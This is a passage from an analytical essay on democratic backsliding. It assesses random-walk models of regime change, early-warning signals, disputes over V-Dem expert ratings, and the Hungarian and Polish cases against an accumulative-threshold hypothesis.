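| Exponent (μ) | Share of tail steps larger than 1 | Share of the tail's total movement from those steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 20% | 73% |
| 2.0 | 9% | 51% |
| 2.4 | 4% | 29% |

At the middle value, fewer than one in ten of these steps account for half of the movement. If the same were true of declining democracies, that would be evidence against the AI papers' first prediction. But the range of estimates is wide, and the steps include improvements as well as declines.

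The time a country spends in roughly the same position, its sojourn time, also has a heavy tail. The estimated exponent implies that spells of at least twenty years are about half as common as spells of at least ten. Japan, for example, became more autocratic in the 1940s, moved rapidly to democracy after the Second World War and has changed little since.

Uhlig and colleagues then tested whether a very simple process could produce such histories. They used a continuous-time random walk, in which a simulated country waits for a random time, takes a random step in each dimension, and repeats. They drew the waiting times and steps from the distributions they had estimated, simulated 10,000 countries for 31 years, and compared them with 108 real countries from 1990 to 2020.

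For the comparison, they measured how far each country had moved after a given number of years, squared that distance and averaged it over the country's history. The simulation closely matched both the average across countries and the differences between them, which span almost a factor of 100. Physicists call this weak ergodicity breaking, which means that watching one case for a long time doesn't reveal how cases behave in general, so a century of Swiss history is a poor guide to a century of Hungarian history.

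### Why a jump is not evidence of a threshold

The simulation has no threshold, because the size of a country's next step doesn't depend on its current position or on how much damage it has already suffered. It still reproduces the broad pattern of recent decades, so that pattern doesn't require thresholds, although it doesn't rule them out. The test is also lenient, because the steps and waiting times were estimated from data that include those decades. Lasting differences between countries could produce a similar spread. One example is wealth, which Brownlee and Miao found to protect democracies.

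The large steps also combine very different events. Examples from Uhlig and colleagues include Japan's post-war transition, the democratic openings in Spain and Hungary, Germany in 1933, Chile's coup in 1973, and the Cuban and Iranian revolutions. Of these, only Germany and Chile are cases of a democracy failing. The researchers argue that these ruptures share common dynamics because they belong to the same heavy-tailed distribution, but unrelated causes can produce similar tails. For example, insurance claims for fires and for floods both include a few enormous losses, although fires and floods work differently.

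Yearly data can also make gradual change look like a jump. A government that passes thirty restrictive laws between January and December may produce the same jump as one that closes parliament in one night. A large jump therefore shows that much changed within a year, but not that it changed through a single act.

Uhlig and colleagues estimated stability by measuring, for each starting point, how long a country took to move more than 0.1 away. They excluded countries that never did so before the data ended, which can make the estimates too low. Suppose one democracy moves away after five years and another is still in place after thirty. Their method gives an average of five years, although the true average is at least 17.5.

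This omission makes stable places look less stable than they are, so it doesn't weaken the finding that only the democratic region remained stable throughout the period. A second stable region, made up of colonies and monarchies, existed in the early twentieth century but dissolved by mid-century, and a stable autocratic region then emerged. Comparisons over time are less secure. Measured stable spells at both extremes are shorter after 1990, but recent spells are also the most likely to be unfinished.

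### Democracies move differently from autocracies

An earlier analysis by some of the same researchers suggests that the pooled pattern may describe democracies poorly. Pirker-Díaz, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Unraveling 20th-century political regime dynamics using the physics of diffusion*, grouped similar country-years and measured how far those countries moved over the next three years. They fitted the formula

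average squared distance = K × t^α

where t is time in years, K is the scale of movement and α describes how movement builds up. Someone who tosses a coin every minute to decide whether to step left or right has an α of 1, so their average squared distance after four minutes is four times that after one. With an α of 0.5 it would only double, and with an α of 1.5 it would be eight times as large.

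Full democracies, such as Norway since 1946, had a low K and an α below 1, so they changed little and usually gradually. Electoral autocracies, such as communist Albania, also had an α below 1 but a high K, so they stood still for long periods and then changed dramatically. Many regimes between the extremes moved like the coin tosser. The published version, *Scaling laws of political regime dynamics* (2025), distinguishes fast-spreading autocracies that are losing stability, randomly moving hybrid regimes, and slow-moving democracies and stable autocracies.

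Many of the largest jumps in the pooled data may therefore come from autocracies. Uhlig and colleagues don't report a separate tail for declining democracies, so we can't tell from their results. But the average full democracy isn't in decline, and Norway's steadiness is weak evidence of how a democracy behaves once a leader starts to attack its institutions. Poland is more informative. Pirker-Díaz and colleagues found that it changed from slow movement to something closer to a random walk between 2015 and 2019, when other researchers also classed it as backsliding.

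The formula covers only three years of movement, which is too short to show damage accumulating over a decade. The researchers also treated countries as independent, although they acknowledge that alliances, trade and neighbouring conflicts affect political change. One group of restricted democracies appeared to move fast only because the scoring doubled their suffrage value from 0.5 to 1 in a single step when they extended the vote. Suffrage barely affects the two dimensions that Uhlig and colleagues used, so this jump doesn't explain the heavy tail they found.

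### Warning signs before a threshold

A system approaching a threshold should recover more slowly from small disturbances, a pattern called critical slowing down. In the two-state equation discussed earlier, the checks recover from a small disturbance at a rate of r = 3x² − 1. This rate falls from 2 under neutral conditions (a = 0) to 0.19 just before the collapse (a = −0.38), so recovery takes about ten times as long.

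When recovery slows, new disturbances arrive before earlier ones have faded, which increases the variance. Each value also becomes more like the one before, which increases the autocorrelation. For small random disturbances of size σ, the variance is σ²/2r, and the correlation between values one unit of time apart is e^(−r). In the example, the variance rises about tenfold and the correlation rises from 0.14 to 0.83. Researchers hoped to use these changes as early-warning signals because they could appear while the score still looks reasonably healthy.

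Yearly democracy scores are badly suited to this method. A ten-year decline provides only ten values, which a researcher has to divide into even shorter stretches to see whether the variance is rising. If a court or newspaper recovers within months, yearly data can't show whether the recovery has slowed. The method also assumes that disturbances are random, but a leader who attacks institutions every year pushes the score in the same direction each time, so successive scores resemble each other whether or not a threshold is near.

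Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, list three kinds of collapse that give no warning: a large outside shock, a chance fluctuation that carries the system across the boundary, and a change in conditions too fast to leave a trend. A coup in a healthy democracy would be an outside shock. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013) add in their review, *Early warning signals*, that slowing down can also occur without a sudden shift.

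The chosen measure may not reveal a threshold even when one exists. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2026), in *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify*, show that stable parts of a complex system can hide early warning signals until the system is very near its threshold. An index of elections and free speech might look steady while the government depends less and less on human soldiers and officials. A heavy tail can't replace the missing signals because, according to *Beyond Critical Slowing Down* (2026), a broader tail doesn't by itself prove that recovery has slowed.

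Tests for approaching thresholds can also give false alarms. Boettiger and Hastings used data from a simulated population, a laboratory population of water fleas and an ice-core record of past glaciation. For each, they fitted one model of a stable system and one of a system approaching a threshold, then generated 500 series from each model. An alarm based on rising variance, set to catch 90 per cent of approaching collapses, also went off in 49 to 93 per cent of the stable series. When they limited false alarms to 5 per cent, the alarm caught only 5 to 25 per cent of collapses.

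Suppose five of 100 democracies are approaching a threshold, and the alarm performs as well as in the best of these three cases. It would correctly flag four or five of those democracies and wrongly flag about 47 of the other 95, so only about one flag in eleven would be correct.

Studying only countries whose democracies collapsed can give misleading evidence of a threshold. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (2012) shows that simulated systems selected because they collapsed by chance can display the same patterns as systems that approached a real threshold. A study of fallen democracies would therefore need to include similar democracies that survived.

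Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, tested whether critical slowing down could warn of collapse in honeybee colonies. Their models of colony collapse predicted it, and sensors can record hive temperature several times a day. The expected trends appeared in real hives, but they barely distinguished colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A fall in average temperature did slightly better. If the signals are this weak with frequent physical measurements, there is little reason to trust them in a few decades of yearly political scores. Sobkowicz (2026) argues in *Below the Surface* that science as an institution may be accumulating hidden damage, and concludes that researchers still have to construct and validate warning signals for it.

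### Two attempts to predict failure

A model can predict failure without explaining its cause. *Trajectory-Aware Reliability Modeling of Democratic Systems* uses 15 V-Dem indicators for 139 countries over about 35 years. The model estimates which indicators help predict others and projects every indicator five years ahead. It then calculates the chance that each will fall below the 20th percentile of past values, which is a measurement cut-off and not a causal threshold.

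The new model predicted most indicators better than a standard survival model, which estimates risk from a country's current condition. Its results against a simpler yearly risk model were mixed. It did better for elected officials and local government, for example, but worse for clean elections and civil participation. Trends in other institutions sometimes improved the forecast, which gives some support to Kasirzadeh's idea that damage spreads between institutions. But a leader who attacks several institutions in sequence would produce the same pattern even if damage to one had no effect on the others.

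Sestak (2026), in *Candidacy and Trigger*, tested a theory of collapse more directly, using data from 1960 to 2023. Its equations describe how inequality within a country changes, based on capital's share of income, the health of the poorest, trade openness and the quality of government. On data held back from the fitting, none of the five versions tested predicted yearly changes in inequality better than guessing the average change every time, except one, which gained a negligible 0.2 per cent with a different measure of inequality.

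A classifier that used many of the same variables, along with market and debt data, did much better. It separated the years before 29 collapses from 60 stable periods. Given one randomly chosen period of each kind, it ranked the one before a collapse as riskier about 91 per cent of the time. The figure was 98 per cent before Sestak corrected for choosing the best version after seeing the results. For coups, the figure was only 79 per cent. The largest differences were already present ten years before the collapse, and conditions deteriorated further in the last three to five years.

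Sestak concludes that lasting weaknesses determine which countries are at risk and outside shocks determine when they collapse. In the decade before a collapse, neither the variance nor the autocorrelation of inequality rose. Sestak treats this as evidence against a slow drift to a threshold, but ten yearly values are too few for such a test, and the differences from stable countries on both measures were small enough to be due to chance. Courts and legislatures could also weaken without either measure rising.

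The 29 collapses include Mexico's currency crisis in 1994, the break-up of the Soviet Union and the peaceful division of Czechoslovakia, so the classifier doesn't specifically test for democratic decline. All 60 stable periods come from just twelve countries, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognize those countries. Sestak warns against reading its scores as probabilities, because a third of the training cases were collapses, a far higher share than in reality. In Sestak's rankings of current countries by risk, the Netherlands moved from 194th to tenth after the addition of market data, although the second ranking covered only 34 countries. A better test will be whether the twenty countries ranked most at risk suffer more collapses between 2026 and 2036 than the twenty ranked safest.

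### The shape that fits best

Of the four shapes of decline described earlier, the pooled trajectories look most like long stability followed by a sudden drop. Brownlee and Miao found that most breakdowns had no measured backsliding beforehand, which fits this pattern. Established democracies usually move gradually, however, so a steady slide or a decline that levels off may describe them better. The slide to a threshold, which the AI claim implies, has the least direct support. The studies don't contradict it, but none isolates a democracy's small losses and shows that they made a later large fall more likely.

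The random walk can be used to test for a link between small losses and later large falls. The order of the steps doesn't matter in the simulation, so shuffling a country's yearly changes should make no systematic difference. If large falls followed runs of small losses more often in real democracies than in the shuffled histories, the random walk would be missing something important. The cause could be accumulated damage or a determined leader who started cautiously, and researchers would need to know the size of each attack to tell the two apart.

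## Disputes over measurement

Most of the counts and trajectories described so far rely on V-Dem's scores, which depend heavily on experts' judgement. If those experts have become more pessimistic over time, scores could fall in countries where little has changed. The rules for turning scores into regime types and episodes can also make a gradual decline look sudden, or hide its most recent years.

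### Are leaders harder to vote out?

In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), Little and Meng defend their earlier finding that measures of electoral competition, like many other indicators they call objective, have not declined over the past decade. An indicator is objective in this sense if qualified people with the same information would give the same answer. Whether the ruling party lost an election usually meets this standard, but whether the election was free and fair does not, because experts have to judge, for instance, whether its flaws were "largely unintentional".

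Ruling parties have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached a term limit 234 times. They made a serious attempt to evade it 60 times and succeeded 34 times, with no clear trend. Governments have jailed more journalists since about 2000, but killings of journalists have declined since about 2008. An average of twelve objective indicators stayed mostly flat in recent years, while average scores from V-Dem and from Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights and civil liberties, fell modestly.

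Little and Meng see two possible explanations for the gap, and both could be partly right. Experts may have become stricter, perhaps because they read more about backsliding. V-Dem's statistical model corrects for an expert who is always harsh, but not for a whole group that becomes harsher. Alternatively, leaders may have turned to subtler methods that the objective indicators miss. But Little and Meng ask why leaders are not staying in power longer if they have weakened people's rights.

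One answer is that incumbents who attack democracy often lose elections anyway. Hern and Jacob, in *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?*, identify 105 elections between 1995 and 2024 in which a leader or party sought re-election during an episode of democratic erosion. The incumbents lost 30 of them, including 22 of the 54 held in democracies. An incumbent's defeat therefore doesn't show that the courts or the press escaped damage.

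The worldwide rate at which incumbents lose elections is also too noisy to reveal erosion in a minority of countries. If leaders in 28 backsliding democracies, roughly the number in V-Dem's latest list, cut their risk of losing from 40 to 20 per cent, the overall rate across 180 countries would fall by about three percentage points. If incumbents normally lose a third of elections, chance alone would typically move a rate based on one election per country by three or four points. Among 90 democracies, the expected fall would be six points and the typical chance variation five. A flat rate is therefore good evidence against a worldwide collapse of electoral competition, but weak evidence against the more limited backsliding that V-Dem reports.

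V-Dem's researchers disagree about how large the decline is. Nord and colleagues report that the world's average Liberal Democracy Index has fallen 10 per cent from its peak with countries weighted equally, and 30 per cent with countries weighted by population. In a commentary printed with the report, four of V-Dem's five principal investigators say some of the report's conclusions are overstated. They prefer to weight countries equally, and they note that 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change in the index between 2024 and 2025.

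### Does experts' pessimism affect their scores?

Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), replied in defense of expert ratings, which several of them help to produce at V-Dem. They argue that an indicator can be easy to reproduce and still be wrong. Coders would all agree on whether a country's official name includes the word "democratic", for example, but that test would count North Korea as a democracy. On the twelve-indicator average, Turkey scores highest in 1980, the year its army seized power. China scores a perfect 1.00 from 1982 to 2017, mainly because its constitution limited leaders' terms and eight of the twelve indicators had no data.

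Little and Meng answer that they never meant the average to score individual countries. This is a fair defence if the errors stay constant, because constant errors don't affect a trend. But Knutsen and colleagues give two reasons why the errors might change. Countries with missing data are more likely to be declining on V-Dem's index, so the average omits some of the countries where a decline would appear. Leaders may also learn to avoid whatever outsiders can easily document. For example, once researchers publish a statistical test for invented vote counts, officials can invent numbers that pass it.

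The evidence against expert bias is mostly indirect. General pessimism among experts should lower scores nearly everywhere, but between 2012 and 2022 the Electoral Democracy Index clearly fell in 32 countries, clearly rose in 11 and showed no significant change in more than 100. Knutsen and colleagues also found that fewer than 1.4 per cent of experts had revised their earlier ratings since 2019, with no general shift towards pessimism. *Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024) found no signs of bias in 19 rounds of surveys about American democracy, though it could not test for bias directly. These results make a uniform bias unlikely, but a bias that mainly affects countries already in the news remains possible.

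Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, ran an experiment with 334 V-Dem experts, 88 per cent of whom thought that democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade. About half judged the global trend before the trend in their own country, and the others did the reverse. On a scale from 0 (substantial decline) to 1 (substantial increase), experts who judged the global trend first gave their own country an average of 0.31, compared with 0.35 for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Answering the global question first did lower ratings of the trend in local restaurant quality, from 0.71 to 0.63.

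Marquardt and colleagues infer that experts can separate global trends from events in their own country, but the experiment doesn't quite establish this. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the effect on democracy runs from −0.11 to +0.02, so it includes an effect as large as the one on restaurants. Experts in both groups had also presumably followed years of news coverage, to which a single question adds little.

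Marquardt and colleagues also compared the experts' opinions with the ratings they had given V-Dem. In their simulations, indicators of liberal democracy changed by −0.03 over roughly a decade when the experts were as pessimistic about the world as those surveyed, and by +0.04 when they were optimistic to the same degree. Marquardt and colleagues consider this difference minor, which is reasonable for a country whose ratings have collapsed. But the average change in these experts' actual ratings was also only −0.03. If the whole link between pessimism and ratings were bias, that bias could account for the average decline, though not for the large falls in particular countries. Democratic decline may also cause the pessimism, since experts who see it in their own country have a reason to be pessimistic about the world.

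### How scoring rules create steps and slopes

A cut-off can turn a tiny change in a score into a change of regime type. The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a research company, rates countries from 0 to 10 and labels those scoring 8 or more "full democracies". According to Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* (2026), the United States fell from 8.05 in 2015 to 7.98 in 2016 and became a "flawed democracy". Its score then fell almost five times as much by 2025 without changing its category.

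Counts of democracies have the same weakness. Nord and colleagues estimate that the world had 87 democracies at the end of 2025, down from a peak of 95 in 2016. However, 21 countries were so close to the dividing line that the true number could be from 74 to 95. The principal investigators call such dividing lines arbitrary, and some of the apparent fall could come from countries whose scores changed only slightly but crossed a line.

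The rules for episodes can make a growing problem seem to level off, because a country enters the count only after losing 0.10. Suppose one more democracy starts to decline every year from 2016, and each loses 0.02 a year. By 2025 ten countries are declining, but only the six that started by 2021 have lost enough to qualify. Since the researchers date each episode from its first year, a graph would show the number rising until 2021 and then staying at six. V-Dem's real count fell from 50 declining countries in 2021 to 44 in 2025. Nord and colleagues warn against treating this as proof that the wave has peaked, because they may later have to add countries to the 2025 count, as they did for 2021. Another 24 countries had already lost between 0.05 and 0.10.

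Some election indicators create the opposite illusion by making a gradual decline look sudden. Experts rate things like fraud only in election years, and V-Dem carries those ratings forward until the next election. If the quality of elections worsened by 0.05 a year for four years, the score would stay level for three years and then fall by 0.20. On a graph, this would look much like a democracy crossing a threshold. This could explain some of the large yearly steps in the statistical studies of country trajectories.

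The practice also affects the American figures for 2025, which still use ratings of the 2024 election. V-Dem notes that this limits how far the Electoral Democracy Index could fall in one year. That index fell from 0.84 to 0.74, while the Liberal Democracy Index, which also covers courts and Congress, fell from 0.75 to 0.57. The stable election ratings for 2025 therefore do not show that the conditions for fair elections stayed the same that year.

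### Three ratings of the United States

Pew Research Center compared how V-Dem, Freedom House and the EIU have rated American democracy:

| Year | V-Dem Liberal Democracy Index (0–1) | Freedom House (0–100) | EIU (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.85 | 90 | 8.05 |
| 2020 | 0.73 | 83 | 7.92 |
| 2023 | 0.79 | 83 | 7.85 |
| 2024 | 0.75 | 84 | 7.85 |
| 2025 | 0.57 | 81 | 7.65 |

All three ratings fell in 2025, V-Dem's by 18 per cent of its scale, Freedom House's by 3 per cent and the EIU's by 2 per cent. Measurement error is unlikely to explain V-Dem's large drop, since V-Dem puts the 2025 score between 0.51 and 0.62, although this is a fairly narrow 68 per cent interval.

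Much of the difference probably comes from what each organization measures. V-Dem's index gives a large role to limits on the executive, the area where the United States declined most. The EIU also counts political participation and political culture, which a president may not change much in a year. The organizations also combine opinions differently. Freedom House's analysts meet to agree on a score, while V-Dem uses a statistical model to combine separate ratings. Finally, equal fractions of two scales don't necessarily represent equal amounts of democracy.

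The choice of rating also affects whether decline looks reversible. Between 2020 and 2023, the United States regained half of what it had lost on V-Dem's index since 2015. Its Freedom House score didn't change in those years, and its EIU score fell slightly.

The labels differ even more than the scores. Freedom House still classes the United States as free, and V-Dem now calls it an electoral democracy. The Polity Project, a fourth rating that no longer appears every year, stopped counting it as a democracy in 2020. Agreement among the ratings that the country has declined doesn't rule out a shared bias, because experts at different organizations follow much of the same news.

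### What would reveal a hollow institution

The dispute matters most for the prediction that formal procedures outlast their function. If that prediction is correct, indicators based on formal rules will be the last to change, because parties remain legal and term limits stay in the constitution. Experts may notice the loss of function much sooner, but outsiders find their judgements hard to check. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* gives the example of Ukraine, where critics could only guess at the experts' reasons when the country's V-Dem score declined under a new government with relatively free elections, varied media and no arrests of opposition leaders.

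We would expect flat objective indicators and falling expert scores if institutions were becoming hollow, but also if experts were becoming gloomier. Comparing different expert ratings helps distinguish these explanations. V-Dem's principal investigators find that, in countries still holding elections, the average quality of elections has stayed level over the past decade, while freedom of expression and association have declined. General gloom should have lowered the election ratings too. But the finding only partly supports the prediction that institutions become hollow, since elections in these countries have, on average, kept their quality as well as their form.

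A better measure would record what institutions do when they come into conflict with the government, using evidence that outsiders can check. For a constitutional court, it could track how often the government loses important cases and whether it obeys the rulings. A drop in losses could mean either that the government has stopped breaking the law or that it has frightened the judges, so researchers would have to compare similar disputes. They would also have to mix old cases in with the new ones they rate, to detect changes in their own standards.

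Existing alternatives solve only part of the problem. The dataset behind *An Events-Based Approach to Understanding Democratic Erosion* records individual events, which makes it clearer what a government did, but it misses events that nobody reports. Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, in *Measuring Backsliding with Observables* (2024), use observable facts to estimate the scores experts would give. They see evidence of backsliding in the results, while Little and Meng emphasize that the changes are tiny and well within the margin of error. The method would also miss a court's decline if the observable facts about the court stayed the same.

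Language models could read far more court rulings than human coders can, but so far researchers have mainly tested whether the models reproduce V-Dem's expert ratings. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) reports that they do this very well. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) repeats the test for 53 indicators in 171 countries, giving a model only the country's name, the year and V-Dem's question. The expert ratings were public before the models were trained, so the models may partly be recalling them, along with any bias they contain. For an independent check, researchers could give the model the rulings themselves, with countries and dates removed.

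## Long case studies of elected leaders weakening checks

A case study can follow what a particular court, parliament or broadcaster did in its conflicts with a government, which a yearly score only summarizes. Hungary is the most informative case for the AI claim. Its government weakened almost every check on its power by passing laws, stayed in office for sixteen years, and then lost an election in April 2026. Hungary therefore provides evidence on how checks fail and which recover after voters have voted out the government that weakened them.

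### How Fidesz rewrote the rules

In April 2010, Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won about 52 per cent of the vote and about 68 per cent of the seats. As The European Conservative points out, it did so under an electoral law from 1990, so Orbán gained this supermajority under rules he had not written. Two-thirds of parliament can amend the constitution, and Hungary has no second chamber or directly elected president to object. Fidesz used this power quickly:

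- **2010:** Parliament created a Media Council to regulate broadcasters and gave its Fidesz nominees nine-year terms. It also let the governing party nominate constitutional judges without the opposition's agreement, and stopped the Constitutional Court from reviewing most laws on taxes and the budget.
- **2011:** Parliament enlarged the court from eleven judges to fifteen and lowered the retirement age for ordinary judges from 70 to 62. It passed a new constitution, called the Fundamental Law, without opposition votes, and then a new electoral law.
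- **2012:** The Fundamental Law took effect. Courts ruled the early retirement of judges unlawful, but the government had already filled many of the posts.
- **2013:** Fidesz wrote several measures that the Constitutional Court had struck down into the constitution itself.

*Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains* (Szelényi, 2026) concludes that Hungary's democratic constitutional order disintegrated within these three years. That fits poorly with the prediction that decline comes in small steps, since a new constitution is a large step. The decline was more gradual in the years that followed. In 2018 the owners of several hundred pro-government media outlets donated them to a single foundation, and the government exempted the merger from competition review. V-Dem has classed Hungary as an electoral autocracy since 2018. In 2023 parliament created the Sovereignty Protection Office,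 which *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* (Carothers, 2026) describes as a means of intimidating non-governmental organizations.

Fidesz also made its changes hard to undo. Only a two-thirds majority can pass or amend cardinal laws. OSW, a research institute in Warsaw, counts about 35 areas that the constitution reserves for such laws, including parts of tax and family policy. Many Fidesz appointees had terms that would outlast several governments. An opposition party that won an ordinary majority could therefore be unable to change much of what it had campaigned against.

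### Four victories and a defeat

The 2011 electoral law cut parliament from 386 seats to 199, abolished the second round of voting and gave a bonus to parties that win districts. If a candidate wins one of the 106 districts by 25,000 votes to 15,000, the 9,999 votes the candidate didn't need are added to the party's national list votes, which help determine its share of the other 93 seats. This bonus and the large number of district seats let the leading party win a much larger share of seats than of votes.

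| Election | Winner | Share of list votes | Share of seats | Turnout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Fidesz | about 52% | 68% | 64% |
| 2014 | Fidesz | 45% | 67% | 62% |
| 2018 | Fidesz | 49% | 67% | 70% |
| 2022 | Fidesz | 54% | 68% | 70% |
| 2026 | Tisza | 53% | 71% | 80% |

The turnout figures come from *Parliamentary Elections in Hungary* (2026), a summary by KSH, the national statistics office. In 2014, Fidesz won less than half of the vote but 133 seats, exactly the number needed for a two-thirds majority.

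On 12 April 2026 the same system worked against Fidesz. Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider whom few Hungarians had heard of three years earlier, led a new party, Tisza. According to Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026), Tisza received 3,385,890 list votes, and Fidesz and its ally received 2,458,337. Tisza won 141 seats, Fidesz 52, and the radical right-wing party Mi Hazánk the remaining six. Turnout was the highest since Hungary became a democracy. Sadurski (2026), in *Special Feature*, points out that the result was almost the same as in 2022, with the parties' names exchanged.

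In RevDem's *Constitutional Enthusiasm in Hungary* (2026), the constitutional scholar Gábor Halmai quotes international observers of the election, who found that "there was no level playing field". Priebus (2026) describes biased media, disinformation and a ruling party that used state resources. She attributes Tisza's success partly to grassroots organizing and a campaign about corruption, institutional reform and the economy.

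Hungary's case complicates the prediction that procedures outlast their function. Public television had kept its form but become what Magyar called a "propaganda factory". Elections had become unfair, but officials still counted the votes, and Orbán gave up office. An expert in 2025 would have been right to give Hungarian elections a low score for fairness, but that score would have been a poor guide to whether voters could still remove the government.

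### What Magyar's government has undone

Magyar took office in May. By mid-July, the government had closed the Sovereignty Protection Office and suspended the news service of public television and radio, according to ABC News' *Hungary passes constitutional amendment to remove Orbán-era president* (2026). *Will Hungary's Liberation From Orbán Lead to Lasting Democratization?* (Szijarto, 2026) reports that the screen went blank except for an apology for years of lying, and then the channel showed a comedy about Stalinist paranoia. The government also set up an agency to recover stolen public assets and began joining the European Public Prosecutor's Office. Parliament limited prime ministers, including Magyar, to two terms.

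The largest change was the seventeenth amendment to the Fundamental Law, which parliament passed on 13 July by 139 votes to six while Fidesz boycotted the session. It ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, an Orbán-era appointee who could have sent new laws to the Constitutional Court for review. Sulyok had to sign the amendment himself, and he said that he respected the letter of the law and had no choice (The Irish Times, *Hungary's president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment*, 2026). In August parliament elected András Baka as president. Fidesz had removed Baka as head of the Supreme Court when it reorganized the court in 2012.

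The amendment also weakened the rules Fidesz had used to protect its system. According to bne IntelliNews' *Hungarian government's planned constitutional change paves way to remove president*, the government's draft reduced the scope of cardinal laws and abolished the Fiscal Council's veto over the budget. These changes should make it easier for a future government with an ordinary majority to pass its own policies.

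Other parts of the amendment are harder to defend. bne IntelliNews' *Magyar's constitutional overhaul tests Hungary's path from Orbán era* reports that a twelve-year limit on service in parliament will stop 22 of Fidesz's 52 members from standing again. According to Ancsy (2026), in *A Fidesz-frakció a Velencei Bizottság delegációjával találkozott Budapesten*, Fidesz has complained to the Venice Commission, a European advisory body on constitutional law, that five constitutional judges also lost their posts early. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026), published before the vote, criticized the lack of due process in the plan to remove the president and the head of the Constitutional Court, and noted that Fidesz had forced judges into early retirement in 2011. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek welcome some of the changes as necessary but think others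 could hinder the return of the rule of law.

In December 2026 Hungary still had Orbán's constitution and electoral system. Magyar has promised a new electoral law, but Sereg (2026), in *A Tisza-kormány kifejezetten élvezi a Fidesz által kialakított választási rendszer előnyeit*, reports that it will take another year and a half to two years. The government started formal work on a new constitution only on 4 December, when it published a bill on the drafting process. Citizens can comment on the bill until 15 January (Molnár 2026, *Már lehet véleményezni az alkotmányozási folyamatról szóló jogszabályt*). Bódog (2026), in *A Miniszterelnökség szerint tudják tartani az ígéretet*, explains that Magyar expects the process to last more than a year and that voters could still reject the text in a referendum. The Mathias Corvinus Collegium, an educational institution in the old network that promoted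 Orbán's ideology, also holds about €1.5 billion in formerly public assets, and Szelényi thinks it may keep operating even if state funding ends.

The most important missing check is one on the supermajority. A single party can still amend the constitution alone, as one could in 2011. Magyar has so far used this power mostly to remove people and rules that protected the old government, and Carothers judges the government's democratic intentions to be serious. But if Magyar's intentions changed, neither parliament nor the president would be much better placed to stop him than they were to stop Orbán.

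### Was there a threshold?

Hungary did have a threshold, but it was a legal one set by the constitution. A government with 133 of the 199 seats can change the constitution or a cardinal law on its own, while a government with 132 needs at least one opposition vote. That one seat, which may depend on a few hundred votes in a single district, therefore has a very large effect.

The two-thirds threshold also makes removed checks hard to restore. Fidesz lost its two-thirds majority in by-elections in 2015 and didn't regain it until 2018, and in November 2016 a constitutional amendment failed by two votes. Losing those seats stopped Fidesz from changing the constitution further, but it didn't bring back the checks the party had already removed, because restoring them would also have required 133 votes. The government could still do damage by ordinary majority, as it did in 2017 with a law that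 helped drive the Central European University out of Budapest.

Any government with between 100 and 132 seats has to govern under the rules the last supermajority left in place. A party with 55 per cent of the seats would have governed under the old constitution in 2009 but under Orbán's in 2026. The two-state equation shows the same dependence on history.

In 2026 Tisza passed the threshold by eight seats, largely because of an electoral system that Orbán's Fidesz had designed for its own benefit. If Hungary had divided its 199 seats in proportion to the votes of the three parties that entered parliament, Tisza would have had about 109. It could have formed a government, but Sulyok would probably still be president and the cardinal laws would still be in force.

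Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, however, describes a different kind of threshold. In her account, damage builds up until a small disturbance brings the system down, whereas Fidesz passed its threshold at the start and did most of the damage afterwards. A defender of her hypothesis could reply that the damage began earlier. Trust in the previous Socialist government had been falling since 2006, when a leaked recording revealed the prime minister admitting that the government had lied, and the financial crisis made matters worse. But the collapse in 2010 was in support for one party. The courts still worked, and they ruled against Fidesz several times before it changed their powers.

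The year 2018 is a weaker candidate for an abrupt change. V-Dem reclassified Hungary that year because its score had crossed a measurement cut-off, and nothing suggests that politics worked differently before and after. The most sudden change in the period was the fall of Orbán's government, which Szijarto describes as an overnight collapse after sixteen years of gradual entrenchment.

Orbán's defeat contradicts the claim that a government can't lose an election once it has captured the courts, most of the media and the electoral rules, all of which he had controlled for more than a decade. It doesn't show that the damage was easy to reverse. Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary's Democracy?*, argues that returning Hungary even to its condition before 2010 will be hard, because capture lasted through four election cycles and new leaders don't have a replacement government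 or judiciary ready. She also cites research finding that most recent U-turns, in which democratic decline is followed by recovery, led to another episode of decline within five years. Hungary therefore shows that capture isn't always irreversible, but much of its effect on institutions persisted after the election.

### Poland had less damage and less power to repair it

Poland comes close to showing what would have happened in Hungary if Tisza had won an ordinary majority. In 2015 the Law and Justice party (PiS) won 235 of the 460 seats in the lower house, enough to pass laws but far short of the two-thirds needed to amend the constitution. PiS therefore weakened the courts through ordinary laws of doubtful legality. Late that year it put its own judges into three Constitutional Tribunal seats that the previous parliament had already filled. In 2017 it gave parliament the power to choose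 most members of the council that nominates judges.

In 2020 the tribunal outlawed nearly all abortions, which set off mass protests. *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries* (Riedl, McCoy and colleagues) attributes the change of government in 2023 to protest combined with elections. The protests revealed how many people opposed PiS, which encouraged opposition parties to build a broad coalition. Together those parties won 248 seats.

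The coalition could govern, but it couldn't easily repair the courts. President Andrzej Duda was an ally of PiS, and overriding his veto took three-fifths of the votes in parliament, or 276 if every member took part. Duda sent the coalition's main court bills to the Constitutional Tribunal, one of the bodies they were supposed to reform. Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS also supported, won the presidency in 2025. In July 2026, Scheppele still described Poland as oscillating between autocracy and democracy.

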